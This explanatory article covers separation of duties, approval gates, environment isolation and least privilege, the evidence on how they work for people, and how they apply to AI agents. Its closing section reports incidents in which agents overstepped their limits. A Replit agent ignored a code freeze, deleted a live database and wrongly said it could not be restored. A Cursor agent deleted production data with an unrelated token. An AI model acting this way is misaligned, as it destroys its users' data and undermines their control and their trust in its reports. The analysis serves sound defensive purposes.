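# Separation of duties, approval gates and environment isolation as controls on AI agents

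## What are these controls, and what were they built to stop?

Organisations that depend on computer systems limit what any one employee can do to those systems. A bank does not let the programmer who writes its payment software install it on the live system without someone else checking it, just as it does not let one clerk both approve an invoice and pay it. The usual limits are a formal procedure for changes, a division of sensitive tasks between people, points where work stops until someone approves it, separate copies of the system for building and testing, and accounts that give access only to what their holders need. Companies and standards bodies designed these limits for human staff. Language models now run commands, edit code and hold passwords, so the same companies have to decide whether the limits still work.

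Suppose a retailer's customer database is full of duplicate records. An engineer writes a short program that merges the duplicates and deletes the leftovers, and a colleague reads and approves it. The program then goes through a pipeline, which is software that carries out a fixed series of steps whenever someone submits new code. The pipeline first runs the program in staging, a system that resembles the real one but serves no customers. If the tests pass, a separate account that neither engineer can log in to applies the program to production, the live system that customers use.

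The engineer may have made a mistake, such as treating a father and son at one address as the same customer. This is insider error, which is accidental harm by someone with legitimate access. Or the program may contain an extra line that sends refunds to the engineer's own bank account, which is fraud. An engineer with a grudge might also wreck the database, which is sabotage. The controls do not all stop these threats equally well.

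### How each control works

Change control is the process by which staff request, review, approve, apply and record changes to a computer system. The reference text for US federal systems is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the current revision in September 2020 and a minor update in August 2025. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change fall under the procedure, review each proposal for its effect on security and privacy, approve or reject it, record the decision, carry out the approved changes, and keep the records. Some organisations give the decision to a committee called a Change Advisory Board. For the duplicate-record program, the process may consist of a ticket, a colleague's approval and a log entry.

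The international counterpart is ISO 27001, the standard against which companies seek certification. Its companion, ISO 27002, explains how to put each control into practice, using "should" where ISO 27001 uses "shall". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) reprints ISO 27002 unaltered. ISO 27002's guidance on change management includes a plan for falling back if a change goes wrong and up-to-date instructions for the people who run the system. It gives the reason for these controls as well: poorly controlled changes commonly cause failures.

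Change control is mainly a defence against mistakes. It does little to stop a thief or saboteur who skips the procedure, because it only covers changes that go through it. NIST addresses that risk in a separate control, CM-5, which requires organisations to enforce restrictions on who can make changes.

Separation of duties (accountants say "segregation") divides a sensitive task so that no person or agent can complete it alone. At the retailer, one engineer writes a change and another approves it. Neither holds the credential (a password, key or token that proves a right to act on a system) for the account that alters production. The Center for Audit Quality, an American auditing body, gives two reasons for dividing work this way in its *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2019). Two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, and they are unlikely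 to make the same error.

These arguments rest on different facts about people. The one about fraud and sabotage depends on the difficulty of recruiting an accomplice. An engineer who wants to divert refunds has to find a reviewer willing to pass the code, and a colleague who refuses may report the attempt to management. NIST accordingly describes the aim of its control AC-5 as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". The control does little once people collude, which is why NIST suggests rotating the staff who give joint approvals.

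The argument about mistakes depends on independence. A faulty change gets through when the author makes an error and the reviewer then misses it:

P(fault gets through) = P(author errs) × P(reviewer misses the fault, given that the author erred)

Suppose the engineer writes a faulty change one time in fifty and the reviewer misses a fifth of all faults. Then one change in 250 is faulty and gets through. But if both learned the database from the same out-of-date diagram, the reviewer will miss nearly all the faults that come from it, and the review will add almost no protection against them.

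The ISO guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists sets of activities that may need separating from one another. One set is initiating, approving and executing a change, and another is developing software and administering production systems. The guidance says small organisations will find this difficult, and suggests monitoring, audit trails and closer supervision where they cannot separate the activities.

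An approval gate stops an action until a designated person or system allows it. It differs from separation of duties, which determines who may do what. Under one of NIST's optional additions to CM-3, organisations use automated mechanisms to block changes until the designated approvals arrive. A stricter version, dual authorisation or "two-person control", requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to selected parts of a system. NIST expects both people to have the skill to tell whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and holds both accountable.

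The gate depends mainly on that expectation being met. It can stop fraud, sabotage and error, but only if the approver understands the change, has time to look at it and is willing to refuse it. Reviewers vary a good deal in this. The approver can also be a program. For example, the retailer's pipeline might halt automatically if the merge would remove more than one per cent of customers. Such a check isn't affected by fatigue, but it catches only the problems its author thought to test for.

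Environment isolation keeps development, test and live systems apart, so that actions in one cannot affect another. The main concern is again error, since developers with access to production can accidentally alter files, run untested code or expose confidential data. The ISO guidance recommends separate physical or virtual environments and advises against copying sensitive information into test systems that lack equivalent protection. It also recommends on-screen labels that identify each environment, though these help only people who read them. No single person should be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval.

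One enhancement of NIST's control CM-4 has organisations analyse changes in a separate test environment before they go live, looking for deliberate harm as well as flaws and incompatibilities. The separation may be physical or logical, meaning that software maintains it on shared machines. If it is logical, the organisation has to decide how strong the mechanism must be.

All of this assumes that damage stays in the environment where it began. If staging contains a production credential, or if staging and production share a storage system, a test run of the merging program can delete real customers. NIST wants test configurations to mirror operational ones as far as practicable, since otherwise the tests prove little. But the more real data and connections staging contains, the more there is to leak or break.

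A sandbox applies the same idea to one program. It is an environment with technical limits on which files, networks and systems the program can reach.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its current task needs. The retailer's separate account, for example, should be able to change the customer table but not read the payroll. This limits the damage from any threat, including a stolen password. It is difficult because somebody has to know in advance what the task needs and keep that knowledge current, so NIST has organisations review privileges periodically and remove those they can no longer justify. NIST also restricts privileges more tightly in production, partly because developers sometimes do not know which business processes depend on which systems.

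### Where they came from

Separation of duties, the oldest of these ideas, comes from bookkeeping. The Center for Audit Quality gives the example of a supply room, where the person who can enter should not also keep the inventory records. Someone who did both could take stock home and change the records to hide it. American law adopted the broader idea of internal control in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which requires public companies to restrict access to assets and to compare their records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals.

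In 1973, the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that a mechanism needing two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, was relevant to computer systems. By 1975, "separation of privilege" was, along with least privilege, a principle for designing protected systems. When different parties hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Those parties could be programs or people.

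Clark and Wilson brought the bookkeepers' concerns into computer security in 1987. Military security policy mostly aimed to keep secrets from people without clearance, but they argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that nobody, including authorised staff, should be able to corrupt the records. In their model, staff never edit important data directly but run certified programs that change it only in valid ways. Each person may run only certain programs on certain data, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. The retailer's arrangement, in which a reviewed program reaches the database through a separate account, recognisably descends from this model.

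A company can separate duties permanently or case by case. Under fixed role separation, developers write changes, release managers approve them, and nobody holds both roles. Under history-based, or dynamic, separation, what a person may do depends on who has already acted on the item. Any engineer may write or review changes, but the system rejects an approval from whoever wrote the change. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a dynamic policy used in commerce that was efficient in practice, but that mechanisms based on the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers could not implement on their own. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly, yet failed both those criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules.

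History-based separation suits small teams, because nobody has to give up writing code to review it. But it needs a reliable record of who did what. If one engineer has two accounts, the record shows two people, and that engineer can review their own code.

### Why financial auditors care

Much of the pressure to maintain these controls comes from accountants. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of most US public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and most large companies must also have an independent auditor examine those controls. Computers produce the numbers, so if anyone could quietly alter the program that adds up a retailer's sales, an auditor would have little reason to trust the total. Auditors therefore examine IT general controls, which the Center for Audit Quality describes as controls in information security, application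 development, and systems maintenance and operations.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for these audits, lets auditors do less testing when a company has good change control. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an auditor who tested an automated control in an earlier year may rely on it again without repeating those tests. Controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective and auditors must continue to test them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control hasn't changed. A calculation that was right last year could be wrong this year if someone has changed it or if the data it uses are no longer sound.

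Auditors grade a control deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and by how large that misstatement could be, whether or not one has occurred. An auditor may therefore fault a retailer whose developers could rewrite the billing program unseen, even if no developer ever did. Small companies have some flexibility, as they do under the ISO guidance, and may use alternative controls if they have too few accounting staff to divide the duties.

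The PCAOB notes that controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against error, and the Center for Audit Quality accepts that collusion, or a manager who overrides the rules, can defeat even a well-designed system. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance", roughly the degree that would satisfy prudent officials in conducting their own affairs.

### How an AI agent gets its access

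An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act with limited human direction, for example by running commands, editing files or calling online services. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, often called a scaffold or harness, reads that text, carries out any tool requests in it, and passes the results back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or someone stops it. An agent asked to remove duplicate customer records might list the database tables, write a program to merge the duplicates, run it, read the error messages and try again, without anyone looking at the individual steps.

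Each of those commands runs under some account, and the account determines what the command can do. An agent that an engineer starts on a work laptop runs under the engineer's account by default, so it can open the files the engineer can open. These may include settings files where earlier logins have left keys and tokens. If the agent needs an online service, the engineer may authorise the connection, and the service then issues a token that lets the agent act on the engineer's behalf. A more careful organisation gives the agent a separate account with its own credential.

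Agents often run with all of their operators' access because lending it takes no effort. Setting up a separate account requires someone to list the permissions the agent will need before anyone knows what the task will involve, and the agent stops partway through whenever it lacks one.

On paper, the existing rules already cover AI agents. NIST applies least privilege to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", and an agent is such a process. Under one enhancement to that control, organisations also prevent designated software from running with higher privileges than its user. An agent with exactly its operator's permissions meets that condition but can still violate least privilege, because an engineer's permissions cover a whole job while the agent's task may involve only one database table.

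Borrowed access can also undo separation of duties. If the engineer writes code, reviews colleagues' changes and keeps a production credential for emergencies, an agent using the same login can write a change, approve somebody else's, and reach the live database directly. History-based separation would still stop the agent from approving its own work, because the record would show the engineer's name on both actions. Giving the agent its own account can weaken that check. If the agent writes a change and the engineer who asked for it approves it, the record shows two parties, although arguably only one was involved.

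### Instructions and enforced restrictions

An instruction, such as "Do not touch production" in a task description, works only if the agent complies. An enforced restriction is a limit that software outside the model applies, so it does not depend on the agent's compliance. For example, a production database that rejects the agent's account will do so whatever text the model produces.

Any of these controls can be either an instruction to the agent or a restriction enforced on it. An approval gate may be a sentence telling the agent to ask before deleting anything, or a harness that holds every deletion until an engineer approves it. Isolation may mean telling the agent which database is the staging copy, or giving it no network route to the production database. As long as the agent complies, the two forms look the same from outside, so a company can rely on an instruction for months while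 believing it is a restriction.

For human staff, the ISO guidance, as the Bureau of Indian Standards prints it, lets an organisation use either access rights or monitored rules to stop one person from changing both development and production. A monitored rule has some force with employees because they can lose their jobs for breaking it. With an AI agent, the same rule depends on how the model behaves and how quickly somebody notices a breach.

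Enforced restrictions work only if someone configures them correctly and the agent cannot change the configuration. NIST tells organisations to prevent ordinary users from disabling or altering security controls, and to separate the people who administer access from those who administer the audit records. An agent that runs under an administrator's account is not an ordinary user, so it may be able to alter the settings meant to confine it.

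These controls also block some legitimate actions, which are called false denials. For example, a rule that forbids all deletions in a customer database protects the customers, but it also stops an engineer or agent from removing duplicates. The easiest remedy is to grant broader access, but unless somebody revokes it afterwards, the next task starts with more privilege than it needs.

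## How well do these controls work on people?

Most of these controls depend on one person noticing another's mistake or refusing to join another's fraud. Some of the most direct measurements of how well people catch mistakes come from hospitals, where observers can watch one nurse check another's work and count the errors that remain. Software companies have relied mostly on surveys, and fraud examiners on collections of detected cases.

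### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose the author of a change errs with probability p, and the reviewer would miss such an error with probability q. If the two failures are independent, they coincide with probability pq. If they have correlation r, the figure is

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The correlation, r, measures how much more often the two failures coincide than chance would predict. When r is 0, the reviewer is no more likely to fail when the author makes an error. When p and q are equal and r is 1, the reviewer misses every error the author makes. The formula is the same whether the author and reviewer are people or AI models.

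If p = q = 0.1, independent failures coincide 1% of the time. With r = 0.5, they coincide 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time. An author working alone would get 10% of changes wrong, so an independent reviewer removes 90% of the faulty changes, while the correlated reviewer removes only 45%.

In the retailer example, even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the rate of faulty changes getting through from one in 250 changes to about one in 100.

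Two people's failures tend to coincide when they share documents and training, and also when the reviewer hears the author's answer before forming a view. An organisation can in principle prevent the second problem just by changing how it runs the check.

### Double-checks in hospitals

In an independent check, the second person works from the original source and reaches an answer before hearing the first person's. In a primed check, the first person shares information that may influence the second. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a medication safety officer's example. A nurse who asks "can you check this morphine?" has told the colleague what the drug is supposed to be, whereas "what is this?" makes the colleague read the label. To check a dose independently, the second person calculates it from the prescription before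 comparing answers.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a paediatric hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded what kind of check was done for each dose. A reviewer who did not know about the checks then compared the observations with patients' medical records to find the errors.

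Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of those doses (1%) got an independent check. Another 92.5% got a primed check, and the remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none.

The mandatory checks made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check (odds ratio 0.89), but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with a useful reduction or a modest increase. The comparison group was small because few doses went without a full check. The study is therefore evidence against the primed check that nurses usually perform, but it included only 36 independent checks, far too few to tell how well those work.

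Checks that nurses chose to do had better results. Policy did not require a check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses did one anyway for 416 of them, and among those, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less severe. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt, and both people attend to it. The doses nurses chose to check may also have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not capture.

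Checking is expensive as well. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

The wider literature is weak. Koyama and colleagues, an overlapping team, systematically reviewed studies up to October 2018. They found 13 that measured either the effect of double-checking on errors or how often nurses did it, and rated only three as good. None measured harm to patients. Two of the good studies measured errors, and their results conflicted.

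One was an observational study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, where the odds of an error were 56% lower when two people checked. The other was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Only a third of the nurses in the double-checking group caught the wrong dose, but that compares with 9% in the single-checking group. Everyone in the double-checking group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-checking group. These differences are large, but with so few pairs the estimates are very uncertain, and Koyama and colleagues classify the result as no significant association. The two groups also handled different drugs, insulin and midazolam, and nurses may be more careful with insulin.

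The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards over 46 weeks. The error rate was 2.12 per thousand with double-checking and 2.98 without. But some types of error were counted only if staff chose to report them, and errors fell on every ward during the study, perhaps because staff knew about it. A later trial of 5,238 insulin injections was more seriously flawed, because nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records for errors in the other group. That probably favoured double-checking, yet the difference in error rates was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many injections.

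A second person may add so little for several reasons. People pay less attention to a task they repeat all day. Each checker may rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior one, as observers saw in the simulation. In one children's hospital in the review, nurses completed most steps of the double-check at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation, arguably the step where a second opinion is worth most, only 30% of the time.

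Written policy doesn't solve this. Halligan and colleagues read the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% required an independent check, but only 26% explained how to do one or why independence matters. Of 48 medication safety officers who answered a survey, 4% thought staff always followed the policy. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a hospital simulation, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check, and only 55% noticed that a drug was the wrong strength or form.

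A signature is therefore poor evidence of a good check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), another systematic review, notes that nurses can mark a check as complete without doing it independently. An approval in a software change log has the same weakness, since it shows who approved the change but not whether they read it.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees that the review by Koyama and colleagues reveals a lack of high-quality studies, but argues that hospitals should keep using independent double checks judiciously. This is reasonable up to a point, because most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. However, Halligan and colleagues cite a review of the aviation and chemical industries that found no improvement in error detection when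 two people did the checking. And if only 1% of mandatory checks are independent, a hospital that wants independent checks will have to do more than require them.

### Approval boards and peer review

The main evidence on software changes comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* sorted respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes went wrong in production (the change-fail rate).

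DORA found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an external body, such as a Change Advisory Board, or a senior manager to approve significant changes. It also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower change-fail rate, and found no evidence that it was. (One sentence in the report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures, but this contradicts the rest of the passage and is probably a slip.) *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by the group's researchers, had already called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage that Vinta Software reprints.

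That claim is stronger than the data support. Two of the four measures are about speed, and an approval board slows changes down almost by definition. A company could therefore score badly without breaking production more often than its competitors. The change-fail rate is more relevant to safety, but DORA only asked respondents to pick one of six bands, and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. If a board cut a company's failures from 14% of changes to 7%, the company's answer would have stayed the same.

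The direction of cause is also unclear, because DORA compared different organisations at one moment instead of following them over time. A company with a fragile system may set up a board because its changes keep failing. DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, which could produce the correlation even if boards did no harm. The sample may also have affected the result. DORA recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that it probably reached mainly organisations familiar with DevOps, a set of methods that favours frequent releases and light approval.

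DORA has a plausible explanation for how boards could make things worse. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier and have a bigger effect on the live system. The survey data supported this hypothesis, though this evidence is also only correlational. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. NIST's skill requirement for two-person control addresses the same problem.

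A separate survey by the research firm Forrester, described in *The New Change Management*, supports this evidence. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the change-fail rate, but effective change management in general correlated strongly with better availability. Forrester criticises organisations for applying heavy procedures to low-risk changes.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied about a million production changes, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate could mean that the boards approved changes without real scrutiny, or that staff prepared their proposals carefully because they knew a board would review them. But a firm whose board rejected nothing all year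 has little direct evidence that the board stopped any bad changes.

DORA recommends peer review, which still separates duties because a colleague on the same team approves each change. It recommends combining this with automated tests and limits. For example, the pipeline might block any change that raises computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

It is less clear how many defects peer reviewers find. DORA's surveys compared the performance of whole teams and did not count the faults that reviewers caught or missed, so they can't be used to estimate q. A company could estimate its own q by planting known faults in code and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as the nursing researchers did with the wrong dose and the wrong drug. A teammate probably has a lower q than a board, because they know the code, but a higher r, because they learned the system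 from the same people and documents as the author. Which effect is larger will vary from team to team.

### Fraud

Separation of duties works against fraud by making the fraudster find an accomplice, so the error rates of nurses and programmers don't show how well it does this. The largest body of evidence comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for, in 143 countries and territories.

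More than half of the frauds occurred because the organisation lacked internal controls or because someone overrode them, according to ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), which draws on the same study. Missing controls were a more common problem than overridden ones. The accounting firm PBMares attributes 33% of cases to a simple lack of controls, 19% to managers overriding existing controls, and 18% to a lack of management review.

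These figures cover only frauds that were discovered. They leave out companies that lacked the same controls but had no fraud, and frauds that controls deterred. They therefore do not show that adding the missing controls would have prevented half of all fraud.

Fraud seems to cost more when people collude. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more colluded. This fits the view that accomplices can defeat controls that would stop or limit a lone fraudster. But large schemes may also need more people, so the number of accomplices may be partly a result of the scheme's size.

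ACFE also compared losses at organisations with and without particular controls. Porte Brown, another accounting firm, reports ACFE's finding that median losses were 55% lower with management review and 49% lower with job rotation and mandatory vacations. Rotation and vacations make sense as controls because a replacement sees the records while the usual employee is away. Refusal to take vacations was among the warning signs with the highest median losses. ACFE describes the link between these controls and lower losses only as an association, and organisations that adopt them probably differ from the rest in other ways.

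Frauds most often came to light through tips, and employees provided 55% of those tips. Internal audit uncovered 15% of frauds and management review 13%. This somewhat supports the idea that involving more people raises the risk of exposure, since each of them might report the fraud.

ACFE's cases cannot show whether two people who must both approve a payment (the "four-eyes principle") are harder to corrupt than one, because the organisations chose their own controls. To find out, researchers would need to assign some people to decide alone and others in pairs, and offer both groups the same temptation.

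### Accidents on live systems

Most data centre operators think that mistakes by staff contribute to their serious outages. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, surveys operators every year. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report that 92% of 220 respondents thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages over the past three years. About three in ten called it a major contributor. When Uptime asked how human error had contributed, 59% of 199 respondents chose staff failing to follow procedures, the most common answer.

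These are opinions rather than findings from investigations, and respondents could choose up to three answers, so they don't show that ignored procedures cause 59% of outages. The survey covers power and cooling problems as well as software. Donnellan and colleagues treat human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause because it is hard to isolate. A faulty update, for instance, might reflect a software defect, a mistaken change or a failed test. In a separate Uptime survey, 87% of 98 respondents who had an outage with some impact thought that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it, although that is easier to see afterwards.

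Staff can also cause an outage while following the procedure. On 28 February 2017, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) were investigating a slow billing system for S3, an online storage service on which many other services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorised member of the team, using an established playbook, ran a command to remove a small number of servers. They entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed many more. Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers, including the index that records where every stored object in the region is. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 was back to normal a little over four hours after the command.

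The employee had legitimate access and a documented procedure, but the tool allowed staff to remove too much capacity too quickly. AWS has since made the tool remove capacity more slowly and refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. This new limit is an automated approval gate. A human approver might also have caught the error, but only by spotting one wrong value in a routine command.

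AWS also had a smaller failure of isolation. It could not update its public status page for the first two hours because the software for editing the page depended on S3.

A month earlier, GitLab, which hosts software projects, had deleted its own live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains what happened. The site used two database servers, a primary with the live data and a secondary that kept a copy in case the primary failed. A surge in load had interrupted the copying. To restart it, engineers had to empty the data directory on the secondary by hand, a job that GitLab had neither automated nor properly documented.

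The copying program then appeared to hang. At about 11.30 p.m., an engineer who thought leftover files might be the cause tried to empty the directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, which had already deleted about 300 GB. The program normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. A colleague knew this but was not around at the time.

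GitLab then discovered that its daily backups did not work. The backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error every time. It emailed warnings, but the receiving system rejected them. GitLab had not turned on whole-disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed that its other backup methods were enough. Nobody was responsible for testing any of this. As with two nurses who each rely on the other, having several layers of protection had let people assume that some other layer was working.

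GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had loaded into the staging system about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying it back took around 18 hours. Changes made during those six hours were permanently lost, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

GitLab's account mentions no approval step before the deletion and no technical block on it, so one tired or confused person could destroy the live data alone. The recovery procedures, which should have limited the damage, also failed, and nobody was responsible for them. In response, GitLab made backups more frequent, planned automated recovery tests and made someone responsible for the data. It also changed the command prompt to show more clearly which server an engineer is using, much like the on-screen labels that the ISO guidance recommends.

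Unlike AWS, GitLab chose not to block engineers from running certain commands. It argued that blocking one dangerous command prevents only one of many ways to lose data, and that it is better to make mistakes easy to reverse. The companies may have chosen differently because the commands were different. AWS could set a minimum number of servers that no legitimate removal should go below. But emptying a data directory was the correct action on GitLab's secondary server, so a general ban would have blocked a legitimate command. A useful restriction would have had to distinguish the secondary from the primary.

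### Does separating environments help?

There is little evidence on how well environment isolation works. The GitLab deletion, which people often cite as a reason to keep test and live systems apart, would have happened even with a perfect barrier around staging, because both database servers belonged to production. Published accident reports also don't show how often isolation works, because a company has little reason to publish a report on a mistake that destroyed only a test database.

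The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that test systems miss some of the failures that matter. DORA notes that a complete copy of production is difficult to build and often prohibitively expensive. Production failures also tend to come from interactions between components that are each working more or less normally, and these interactions may never occur in a test environment. Some organisations therefore test their recovery plans on production, for example by switching off equipment. In DORA's 2019 survey, 40% of respondents did some form of this at least once a year.

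Isolation can also make recovery harder. GitLab restored its database from a copy that existed only because engineers regularly loaded production data into staging. If GitLab had kept all live data out of staging, it would have had no recent copy to restore.

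## What happened when agents doing ordinary work reached live systems?

In 2017, an engineer accidentally deleted GitLab's live database while trying to fix another problem. AI agents have since had similar accidents during ordinary work rather than security tests. In two of the best-documented cases, agents deleted databases at small companies, whose founders described what happened in detail. Two more cases come from Amazon, where the public record consists mostly of leaked documents, accounts from anonymous employees, and the company's denials.

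### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article that the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes.

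The agent could write to the app's live data because, according to SaaStr, Replit at the time gave each app a single database for both development and real users. Lemkin's team had not realised this.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent also deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

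The freeze was only an instruction, which Lemkin could repeat but not enforce. A company with its own pipeline can set it to reject changes during a freeze, but SaaStr found that nothing in Replit's design allowed this.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he tried anyway and recovered it by hand. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's answer deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the answer may have been a mistake. Lemkin was getting his recovery advice from the agent that had caused the accident. He told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim.

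When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. Press reports repeated this widely, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the earlier command. The agent's permissions are better evidence, since they allowed it to delete the live data with one command.

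Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode that let users talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the first version of the separation covered new apps and left developers to move changes into production manually.

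Replit's current documentation describes a more developed arrangement, in which the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. To look at live data, the agent uses a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. When the agent adds or removes tables and columns in development, those changes reach production only when the user publishes the app. The publishing tool flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the production database with the changes applied, and waits for approval before applying anything to production.

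Replit users also have more ways to recover data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, they can return the production database to an earlier point in time. If someone deletes a production database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days.

This replaces an instruction with an enforced restriction, at least for direct edits to live data. Changes to the database's structure still depend on the user's approval, and a careless user could approve a harmful one. For example, if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when prompted by the publishing tool, the tool deletes the column's data. Some apps also use an outside database through connection details the user has added, and the user presumably has to arrange the separation for those.

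Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's accident.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It rented its servers and storage from a hosting company called Railway and, unlike Lemkin's app, had a separate staging environment. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a routine task in staging to Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

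On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent encountered a credential mismatch. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk), using a token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over everything in the account. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

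The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

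PocketOS had given the agent written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken every principle it was given. The press called this a confession, but it is weak evidence for the same reason as the explanation Lemkin received.

One of the rules in the reply also had a gap. It forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them, but git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command. A human engineer would surely see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion too, and perhaps the model should have as well. But a written rule lists the dangers its author thought of, and the agent has to extend the list sensibly. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce the limits.

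Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main sequence of events. The agent's request had a valid token, so Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it commands, carried out the request as it would for any customer's program. Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, a 48-hour window to undo it, but this covered only volumes deleted through its website, the route people usually took. Deletions through the API took effect at once.

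The two accounts conflict on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not, so every token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but that its setup screens did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path produced the broadest token. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS could have followed least privilege and did not, though the setup design made that mistake likely. Crane may still be partly correct, because none of the token types Abdelwahab lists appears to limit a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

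They also differ on the backups, probably because Crane wrote before the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any, and it restored all of PocketOS's data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the restoration. More than 30 hours after the deletion, however, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so the backups were of little help to a small business during a busy weekend.

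Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those made through the API, and also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promises to look again at how the website presents token permissions.

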